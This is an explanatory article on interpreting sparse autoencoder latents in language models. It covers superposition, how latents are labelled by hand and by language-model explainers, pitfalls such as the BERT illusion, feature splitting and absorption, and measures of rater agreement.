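# Explaining sparse autoencoder latents by hand and by language model, and testing the explanations in specialised domains

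## What a latent is and what an explanation of it claims

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can describe. Each part is a latent, a unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer whose value is zero on most inputs. (Many papers call latents "features".) Training gives each latent a number but doesn't describe what it responds to. Before anyone can use latent 3450 to monitor or steer a model, somebody has to find out that it responds to Arabic script and write that down. This written statement, usually a phrase or a sentence, is called an explanation of the latent.

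### Neurons, directions and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called its activations. A neuron is, roughly, one position in such a list. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define it more exactly as one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer, and count it as active on an input when its value is positive. Labelling the neurons would be enough if each one responded to a single recognisable thing.

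Most neurons in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

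Neurons that respond to many properties are usually attributed to superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five properties of the input in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and lost the other three. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so the presence of one property looks like the faint presence of its neighbours, but this interference does little harm when the properties seldom occur together. Larger spaces have room for far more properties, because although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially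 with n. Under superposition, each property is stored as a direction involving many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many properties.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly on A but has three equally likely tokens to choose from on the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron that responds to two kinds of input therefore gives better predictions, even though the network has no superposition.

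With a sparse autoencoder, researchers look for the directions instead of the neurons. Write x for the layer's activations at one token, a vector of d numbers. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take over from Bricken and colleagues as their baseline, an encoder turns x into n latent activations z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

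$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each row of W_enc belongs to one latent. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from x, multiplies the result by that row, adds the latent's own bias, and replaces a negative answer with zero (the job of ReLU). Each column of W_dec also belongs to one latent and is that latent's direction. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation, plus the offset. Training minimises

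$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term, the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ, pushes most of them to zero. Since n is normally larger than d, an autoencoder without this sparsity penalty could reproduce x perfectly with latents that mean nothing. The penalty has a side effect, which is that it also shrinks the activations that survive. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and use a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latent activations at each token and sets the others to zero.

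Autoencoders vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons with autoencoders ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, while Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Of those 16 million, 7 per cent were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. Gao and colleagues also cite an earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Very few latents are active at once. In the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 are non-zero at a time.

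### The evidence about a latent

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Passages on which the latent is active are positive examples, and the rest are negative examples. Negative examples far outnumber positive ones, since by the same paper's estimate a latent is active on less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant contexts. A negative example drawn at random for the Arabic-script latent will therefore be something like an English paragraph about football, and almost any explanation containing the word "Arabic" will be enough to tell it from a positive one. A hard negative, such as a passage of Hebrew, is chosen because it resembles the positives, which makes it a much stronger test of the explanation.

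Positive examples also differ in strength. Researchers commonly rank them by activation and divide the ranking into deciles, ten groups of equal size. Bricken and colleagues instead used eleven intervals of equal width between zero and the latent's maximum. Both methods include weaker examples, because many units that seem to have one meaning in their strongest examples turn out to have several in weaker ones. But Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from all ten deciles can be too broad to mean much, while those written from the strongest examples alone tend to be concise and specific but fail on the weaker ones.

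A latent's effect on the model's output is also evidence of what it represents. Multiplying the latent's direction by the weights between it and the output gives each token in the vocabulary a logit weight, which estimates how much the latent raises or lowers that token's chance of coming next. The tokens with the highest logit weights are the ones the latent promotes. The estimate is close in a one-layer model, because the effect is nearly linear, and rougher in a deep model. More direct checks are setting the latent to zero to see which predictions change (ablation), or holding it at a high value to see what the model writes.

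### Three different claims

An explanation as short as "Arabic script" leaves open which of these it asserts:

1. The latent fires on X.
2. The latent fires on nearly all X and on little else.
3. The latent makes the model do Y.

An explanation can be right about a latent's strongest examples but wrong about its other activations and its effect on the model's output. Suppose a latent's twenty strongest examples are all names of fruit, so a labeller writes "names of fruit". The text contains 1,000 fruit names, and the latent is active on the 200 that appear in the ingredient lists of recipes but not on the 800 elsewhere. It is also active, more weakly, on 300 other ingredients such as flour and butter. The latent therefore misses 80 per cent of fruit names, and 60 per cent of the words on which it fires are not fruit. A researcher then sets the latent to zero and runs the model again. The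 probability of fruit names does not change anywhere, but the probability of a comma after each ingredient drops, so increasing the latent's activation would produce more commas rather than more fruit names.

The Arabic-script latent, which Bricken and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to check, does much better, though not perfectly. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active, so little else activates it strongly. The claim that it is active on nearly all Arabic script is weaker. In a random sample, the latent was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent was active in exactly those places. The tokens it promotes are mostly Arabic characters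 or fragments of them, and ablating it worsened the model's predictions of Arabic text. The ablation result is especially important because the autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, without information about what the rest of the model does with them, so a latent could in principle reflect a pattern in the data that the model never uses.

The two halves of claim 2 are called recall (the share of X on which the latent fires) and precision (the share of its firings that are X). The same two measures apply to an explanation treated as a rule for predicting the latent, and a bad explanation can score well if the score mostly reflects only one of them. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" covers all of the unit's positive examples, so it got a high score from a method that mostly measured recall, even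 though it wrongly predicts that the unit is active on every other "stop".

The claim about output can also be true when no simple claim about input is true. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B model that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. The latent activates where such words are likely to come next, so a reader would have to predict the text as well as the model does to find the pattern in positive examples.

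### Bad explanations and bad latents

An interpretable latent can be given a bad explanation. For example, a latent might be labelled "names of fruit" when "an item in an ingredient list, with a comma to follow" would describe it well. Other latents are uninterpretable. If a latent fires on fruit names, semicolons in statutes and the German word for Tuesday, with no consistent effect on the output, no short statement covers it, and a more careful labeller would not help. Paulo and colleagues accept that some latents may have no simple interpretation and expect explanations of them to score badly. Bad explanations of interpretable latents also score badly, so a low score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

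A latent that looks uninterpretable may also just be unfamiliar. Bricken and colleagues found three latents that fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. One preferred letters and one preferred digits, but the third followed no rule that they could see. Then they noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces, and realised that it fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text. A labeller who hadn't thought to decode the examples would have judged the latent uninterpretable. Elhage and colleagues similarly remark that if the protein-folding system AlphaFold had found some important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first.

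An explanation can also describe a latent's positive examples correctly while the latent fails to activate on other text that fits the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this failure without using explanations. They gave a language model 15 positive examples of a latent, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79 per cent of the failed passages as indistinguishable from real positive examples, compared with 83 per cent for actual positive examples, so most of the failed passages were sound and the latents had missed them. The rate among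 all latents could be quite different, because the study had to exclude most of the latents it sampled, either because they were too rare or because they stopped activating when their examples were shortened.

### Splitting and absorption

Two known behaviours of sparse autoencoders explain many such gaps. One is splitting, in which a single concept is spread over more latents as the autoencoder gets larger. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in an autoencoder with 512 latents, three in one with 4,096 and many more in one with 16,384. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a Gemma 2 autoencoder with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless if the labeller notices it. However, the explanation "base64" is true of all three latents in the 4,096-latent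 autoencoder but wrong about each if it means that the latent fires on nearly all base64.

Absorption is a worse problem. Latent 6510 in another of the Gemma autoencoders fires on tokens that start with "s" reliably enough to look like a detector for that letter, but it doesn't fire on "short". For that word, a more specific latent represents the first letter in place of latent 6510. This is latent 1085, which fires on "short" and its variants and whose direction includes a "starts with S" component. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latent 1085, the model's preference for the right first letter dropped sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" component from it first, the ablation had no significant effect.

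This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Every "short" starts with "s", so separate latents for the two properties would both have to activate on the token, while a single combined latent can represent both. If the two directions are perpendicular and of length one, and both properties have strength one, combining them reduces the penalty from 2 to √2 with no loss in reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial properties. When these occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one cleanly. When one could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general property did not activate when the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that average sensitivity fell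 as autoencoders got wider.

The one-sentence explanation "tokens that start with S" is false of latent 6510. An accurate explanation would have to list the exceptions, such as "short", which nobody could guess from the positive examples because they never appear there. Only negative examples that fit the description, here tokens that start with S but don't activate the latent, can reveal them.

People can read the examples and write an explanation by hand. Alternatively, a language model, called the explainer, can write one from the same kind of examples, and a scorer, usually another language model, can test it by using it to predict where the latent is active. A person can follow up an odd clue like the six spaces, but nobody will read examples for 16 million latents. Both methods depend on recognising what the positive examples have in common, which is easy enough with fruit or Arabic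 script. With protein sequences or radiology reports, both the interpretability researcher and the explainer may lack the concept. The question is which method people can trust, and for what material.

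## Labelling latents by hand

To label a latent by hand, a person reads passages that activate it, guesses what they have in common, and then looks for text that would prove the guess wrong. The last step takes the longest, and several well-known studies skip it.

### The procedure

There is no standard protocol. The steps below combine precautions that research groups have mostly taken separately. They are meant to catch mistakes like the one in the imaginary example, where somebody labelled a latent "names of fruit" although it fires on items in ingredient lists.

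1. Draw the latents at random and keep every one drawn. A researcher who browses until something recognisable turns up learns that such latents exist, but not how common they are. If some kinds of latent are to be left out, decide this in advance and count them. Before their ratings, Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 of the 4,096 latents in their main autoencoder (168 were dead and 292 fired on less than one token in a million), so the ratings describe the other 89 per cent.
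2. Lay out positive examples from several activation levels, with the active tokens marked, next to negative examples. Some of the negatives should be random and some hard. For the fruit label, a story set in an orchard would be a good hard negative.
3. Write an explanation that could turn out to be wrong. Almost nothing contradicts "food-related text", whereas "fires on names of fruit wherever they occur" can fail.
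4. Try to break the explanation with new passages. The labeller runs the model on "She ate an apple on the train" and on "200 g flour, 50 g butter". The latent stays at zero on the apple and fires on the flour, so the label is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. The labeller changes it to "items in an ingredient list" and tests the new version on other passages, perhaps a list of tools, because the passages that prompted the change can't also confirm it.
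5. Record a level of confidence, how many new passages were tried and how many failed, and allow "no explanation found" as an answer. Ten successes out of ten sound conclusive, but an explanation that fails on 26 per cent of passages would still get through ten random ones about one time in twenty.
6. Give the latent to a second person who has not seen the first label, any label suggested by a model, or the name of the autoencoder. Mixing in some sets of unrelated passages shows how often raters find a pattern where there is none.

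### The BERT illusion

Labels based on the strongest examples from a single body of text can be badly wrong, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

One of these was neuron 221, whose top sentences differed across three datasets even though the model was the same. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, they included several that asked what a particular song means. Anyone labelling the neuron from these would have written "questions about the meaning of songs". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and reported events, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium in 2006. In a sample from online novels, they described characters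 taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To find out how common this was, two annotators judged whether each of 87 sets of ten sentences had a pattern. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were the top ones for a neuron, the top ones for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron sets and in only 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random, so they weren't imagining the patterns. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets from random directions, though there was no reason to think the model used those directions. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

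Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error and partly to the layout of the space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to share a topic even if the direction means nothing. Some directions did track particular words. In any one corpus, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, but only 7.4 per cent did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences.

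Weaker activations help because the top ten sentences are only 0.006 per cent of the 164,246. Sentences further down the ranking come from more parts of the region, so a topic that the top sentences shared only because they were neighbours should fade, while a property that the neuron tracks should persist. Negative examples help too. If many questions about songs produce low activations in neuron 221, being about a song isn't enough to activate it. If the whole sample came from Quora, neither precaution would reveal the sentences with dates, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

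Their experiment used BERT's neurons, which have some value for every sentence, so it can't show how often the illusion affects sparse autoencoder latents. The risk is probably greater in specialised work, because the text is less varied. Radiology reports from one hospital are a much narrower sample of language than Quora, and a latent labelled from them may turn out to respond to that hospital's template.

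### The rating studies of 2023 and 2024

The best-known early studies used human raters to find out how interpretable latents are in general, rather than to produce labels for use. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. One of them scored 412 activation intervals taken from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. He first formed an interpretation from the examples at all levels and the tokens that the unit promoted. He then scored each interval as follows:

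| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit of the highlighted tokens | 0–5 |
| Fit of the promoted tokens | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size from the rest | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens can't also earn the extra point. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and the median interval from a latent scored 12. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretation better than weaker ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports the same difference in intruder tests, where a person who has no explanation picks the passage that doesn't belong. People were right 78 per cent of the time on the strongest examples and 65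 per cent overall.

The total score doesn't show which claim about a latent has failed. Bricken and colleagues regarded latents scoring above 8 as quite interpretable, but a latent can reach 11 even if none of the tokens it promotes fit the explanation. The rubric also has no item that depends on negative examples, so the Gemma latent that fires on words starting with "s" but not on "short" could not lose points for missing "short".

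Two Google DeepMind studies in 2024 used human ratings to compare autoencoder designs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested a gated design, which separates deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how strongly. Raters saw latents in random order and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable, entering an explanation if they had one. Five raters covered 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven covered 192 from Gemma-7B. The researchers scored the answers 2, 1 and 0, and gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). They concluded only that gated latents were at least comparable. The blinding was incomplete, because a technical problem let raters know which Gemma latents came from attention layers.

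The raters in that study tried to explain the highest-activating examples in particular, the weakness that the BERT experiment had exposed. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead showed raters examples from the full range of activations. They compared gated and TopK autoencoders with JumpReLU ones, in which a latent stays at zero until it passes a learned threshold. Five raters each judged whether one latent from each of 81 autoencoders was mostly monosemantic, giving 405 ratings. The three designs got similar ratings. However, with 135 ratings per design, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

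In both DeepMind studies, a "Yes" means that the rater found an explanation that seemed to fit. The rating task ended before step 4, so a "Yes" doesn't establish that the explanation would predict the latent's behaviour on new text.

### Raters who start from a model's explanation

In more recent studies, people often judge text that a language model has already written. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of interpretations that an automated agent had produced for 40 latents. Each interpretation covered what activates the latent, what it does to the output, and its function. In *ADAPT* (2026), which generates prompts that activate a latent, annotators saw an explanation of the latent and its strongest examples, then rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the same pattern. *C²R* (2026) is an exception, because its three annotators repeated both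 the explaining and the judging on 30 latents.

Judging a finished explanation is easier than writing one, and it gives weaker evidence. Someone who reads twenty recipe passages with the fruit highlighted would probably accept "names of fruit", "ingredients" or "sweet foods" as plausible. Two people asked to write a label from scratch might well choose different ones, which would show that the examples fit more than one label.

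### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of latents on which two raters gave the same answer. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, since two people who say "interpretable" nine times out of ten will agree on 82 per cent of latents without looking at them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

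$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them at random. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding up the products gives p_e. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. By the usual rule of thumb, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

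The BERT study shows how much difference the correction makes. The kappas in this table are calculated from its published counts, assuming the same two people judged every set. Two kappas are ranges because the counts don't show which annotator saw the pattern when only one did.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
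| Neurons | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | about 0.7 |
| Random directions | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | −0.1 to 0 |
| Random draws | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 0.14 to 0.26 |

For random directions, 82 per cent agreement is no better than chance, because the annotators reported a pattern almost every time. There were too few sets without a pattern to show whether they could tell these from sets with one. The random draws are more worrying, because the annotators split on 11 of 29 sets, and a single annotator would have reported a pattern in some of those.

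Agreement on latents looks better. In *From Input to Output*, the annotators agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible enough to pass for 37 of 40 latents (kappa 0.83). They agreed less often on the relation label, a category they also chose for each latent (70 per cent, kappa 0.58). These figures are fragile because the sample is only 40 latents. One more disagreement about plausibility would have lowered the kappa from 0.83 to about 0.77.

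Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report 84.2 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.79 in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. Raw agreement is 8 percentage points lower than the plausibility figure in *From Input to Output*, but the kappa is nearly the same because their raters chose among more categories and would have agreed less often by chance. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 25 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the plausibility decision.

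### How suggestions from a model affect the labels

Mai and colleagues studied whether language models draw connections that the evidence doesn't support. To find out which kinds of latent became more or less active when a prompt warned the model against doing this, they sorted latents into 17 categories, such as "Causal Reasoning" and "Positive Behaviors", plus "Uncategorized". OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggested categories for each latent based on its top-activating tokens and some example contexts. Two human experts then assigned categories separately, using the same tokens and contexts and GPT-4o's suggestions, and a third settled their disagreements.

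The two experts worked independently of each other but not of GPT-4o, so the kappa of 0.79 is not evidence that two people would reach the same label from the examples alone. If, for example, both experts had accepted GPT-4o's suggestion on the same 70 per cent of latents and agreed on half of the rest, their overall agreement would have been 85 per cent, almost exactly the published rate. They may have accepted far fewer suggestions, but the agreement rate doesn't rule out this scenario. GPT-4o is also an awkward choice because it was one of the models that saw connections too readily. On ten stories in which two events might or might not be connected, it gave an average rating of 5.21 on a seven-point scale where 4 means uncertain. The story task doesn't test whether it does the same with lists of tokens.

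*RDMA* (2025), which describes a system that finds mentions of rare diseases in patients' notes, illustrates how hard agreement figures are to interpret. A human annotator agreed with earlier annotations made without the system at a kappa of 0.454, and with annotations made with its help at a kappa of 0.810. The paper presents this as a large improvement in the quality of the annotations, which may be right. But the annotator was reviewing cases that the system had selected, and agreement would also rise if the system had influenced both sets of judgements. Telling these explanations apart would require labels made without the system's help by people who know the diseases.

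The easiest safeguard is to have raters commit to a label before they see the suggestion, and to record how often they change it afterwards. Researchers could also attach deliberately wrong suggestions to a few latents and count how many the raters accept.

### What reading catches and what it misses

Reading the examples can show that a latent scored too low because the test was flawed. Besides rating latents, Bricken and colleagues wrote simple rules for recognising certain kinds of text and compared them with particular latents. Their rule for DNA accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and its correlation with the DNA latent was 0.8. When they read a sample of the disagreements, all but two were DNA sequences, often in a form that the rule missed, such as triplets with spaces between them. For the base64 latent the correlation was only 0.38. They mostly blamed the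 rule, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, a different encoding with its own latent.

Reading also catches wrong explanations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had GPT-4o explain the latents that worked best as classifiers on various datasets, and a manual check found some incorrect explanations and some latents with no apparent connection to the task. A person who finds such an error can usually tell whether the explanation is too broad or too narrow, or whether the latent responds to a mix of unrelated things, and so knows what to try next.

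The drawback is that people can examine only a few latents by hand. Bricken and colleagues said their sample was small because the work was laborious, and the human checks of 2026 covered 30 or 40 latents at a time. A random sample of that size can roughly show how many labels are good, but it can't show whether the label of any particular latent outside the sample is good. Detailed case studies are even less representative. Bricken and colleagues left latents for things like fantasy games out of theirs, because a simple rule for recognising such text would be hard to write.

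A rater's ignorance of the field is harder to fix, because a larger sample doesn't help. The DNA latent also fires on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT". A biologist would recognise 5' as one end of a DNA strand and expect a sequence to follow, so the activation would make sense to them. An interpretability researcher who had never seen the notation would probably record it as a stray activation on punctuation. A second researcher who didn't know the notation would probably do the same, and their kappa would rise because it measures whether raters agree, even if they agree on the wrong label. For protein sequences or radiology reports, at least one rater therefore has to be a subject expert.

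## How a language model writes an explanation

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model instead of a person to explain neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI released open-source software that does the same for sparse autoencoder latents, and Paulo and colleagues later released a library called Delphi.

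### The standard pipeline

Delphi first runs a large body of text through the model and records where each latent is active. The choice of text limits which latents it can explain. In the 131,000-latent autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent of latents never fired on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a general text collection, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1 per cent never fired. A latent for a rare finding on chest scans might have no examples unless the collection includes radiology reports.

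Delphi then takes 40 positive examples of each latent, each 32 tokens long, and asks the explainer to state briefly what they have in common. The explainer was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Bills and colleagues had listed each text's tokens in a column, with their activations beside them. Delphi instead keeps the passage in one piece, puts markers around the active tokens and lists their activations afterwards. Short passages take less compute to process, but Paulo and colleagues expect poor explanations of latents that depend on longer stretches of text.

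For the imaginary latent that fires on items in ingredient lists, a much shortened prompt might look like this:

```
In each passage, the words between << and >> activate the same latent.
The numbers give the strength of the activation. State in one sentence
what the marked words have in common.
```

1. For the filling: 3 <<apples>>, 2 <<pears>>, 1 tbsp honey
   (apples 9, pears 8)
2. You will need 2 <<bananas>>, 1 <<lemon>>, 100 ml cream
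   (bananas 9, lemon 8)
3. 200 g <<flour>>, 50 g <<butter>>, 1 egg
   (flour 3, butter 2)
```

The explainer might return "Names of ingredients in recipes, especially fruit." This is better than "names of fruit", but it doesn't explain why the last item in each list is never marked. The latent fires only where a comma follows. The evidence for that is in the unmarked words, which the explainer has no instructions to consider.

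Paulo and colleagues tried variations of their prompt on about 500 latents. They scored the explanations by detection, in which a scorer uses the explanation to predict whether a passage activates the latent, and by fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The table gives the median accuracy for each variation.

| Explanation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
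| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Standard prompt, 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Only 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| No activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Explainer reasons step by step first | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Smaller explainer (Llama 8B) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Examples from all ten deciles | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The size of the explainer made the most difference, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 70B. Step-by-step reasoning took much longer and did not improve the explanations. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, it made them vaguer because the model focused on irrelevant details. Both results come from 2024 models and may not hold for current ones, which are much better at reasoning.

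### Strong examples or all of them

Explanations written from examples at all activation levels seem slightly better than those written from only the strongest examples. However, the scoring examples also came from all ten deciles, which favoured explanations written from that same range. EleutherAI makes the same point about a similar result of its own.

The average difference is small, but the differences on individual latents can be large, in either direction. For one Gemma latent, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from all levels led to one that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from all levels led to a vague one about tokens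 near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

It is hard to know in advance which kind of sample will give the better explanation of a latent, so it makes sense to write one explanation from each kind and keep the one that scores better on fresh examples. This is practical because explanations cost little to write.

### Adding negative examples

Delphi's explainer sees only positive examples, so it has little evidence of where a pattern stops. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt with ten positive and ten negative phrases, both drawn at random. Jiang, Sun and colleagues used latents to find differences between large collections of text, where a wrong label leads directly to a wrong finding. They mostly reused 61,521 existing descriptions of latents from a Llama 3.3 70B autoencoder. But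 before summarising how the answers of different chatbots varied, they relabelled the 200 latents that differed most, to reduce errors caused by bad labels.

Random negatives are easy to find but rarely test an explanation well. For the ingredient latent, a hard negative such as "An apple and a pear lay on the table" is far more useful, because it mentions fruit but the latent doesn't fire on it.

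Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore latents with more than one meaning. They therefore choose negative sentences that closely resemble the positive ones, to show when an explanation is too broad. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods. Their own explainer produced better explanations when it refined them over several rounds and when it wrote them as separate components, which should suit a latent with two unrelated meanings.

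Text that activates similar latents is another source of close negatives. EleutherAI looked for latents whose decoder directions were close to that of the latent under study. If an autoencoder has split base64 among three latents, text that activates either of the other two can be used to test whether the explanation captures what is particular to the one under study. But similar latents are often active on the same passage, so some of the supposed negatives are really positives. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem and put the results in an appendix. However, Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

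### Adding the tokens a latent promotes

Explanations based on positive examples can also miss how a latent affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. EleutherAI found an example in Pythia, a small open model, where one latent fired on various prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks. The explainer at first found no pattern in them. After reading the list of tokens that the latent promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its explanation to mention female pronouns.

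Paulo and colleagues generated separate explanations of how latents affect the model's output. They cut ten prompts off at the first token on which the latent fired, strengthened the latent there, and showed the explainer which next tokens had become more likely. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better output explanations, so the latent for words about reputation is not an isolated case.

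Detection and fuzzing test only whether an explanation identifies the text that activates the latent, so describing the latent's output correctly doesn't raise the score. This may be why EleutherAI saw no significant improvement in scores when it gave the explainer more information, including promoted tokens. Combining the two kinds of evidence in one phrase can also mislead readers. "Female pronouns" correctly describes what the Pythia latent promotes, but most readers would think the latent fires on "she", when it fires on the tokens before it. It is safer to write one sentence about when the latent fires and another about what it promotes.

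It is still common to give the explainer both kinds of evidence. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 explain latents from positive examples and effects on the output. To find out what each of 128 "experts", or subnetworks, does in one layer of a Qwen model, they sampled up to 2,000 latents per expert. They concluded that one expert mostly handles Java and another front-end web code. A few random mistakes wouldn't matter among so many explanations, but conclusions like these could be wrong if GPT-5.5 tended to write "web development" for every unfamiliar kind of code.

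### Typical errors

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this mistake. Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their explanations, labels one Gemma 2 9B latent as web development or programming instructions. When a language model was asked to write a sentence to fit this label, it wrote one about HTML, and the latent stayed at zero. The paper's own explanation named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A sentence written to fit that explanation produced an activation of 135.5, above the highest value stored on Neuronpedia, 80.6.

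The Neuronpedia label probably came from GPT-4o-mini, the site's default explainer, but stronger models also make mistakes. GPT-5 described a latent in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". The latent did not activate on a sentence beginning "The analyst checks the figures twice", but it activated strongly on a sentence with three invented film titles containing "Hates".

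The Dart label is too broad. The explainer identified the text as code but did not identify the language, and similar errors seem likely in any field where a model can identify the general subject but not the finer distinctions. The other label fits its examples, because "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", but the latent does not activate on other verbs of that kind. A few negative examples with ordinary verbs would have ruled that label out.

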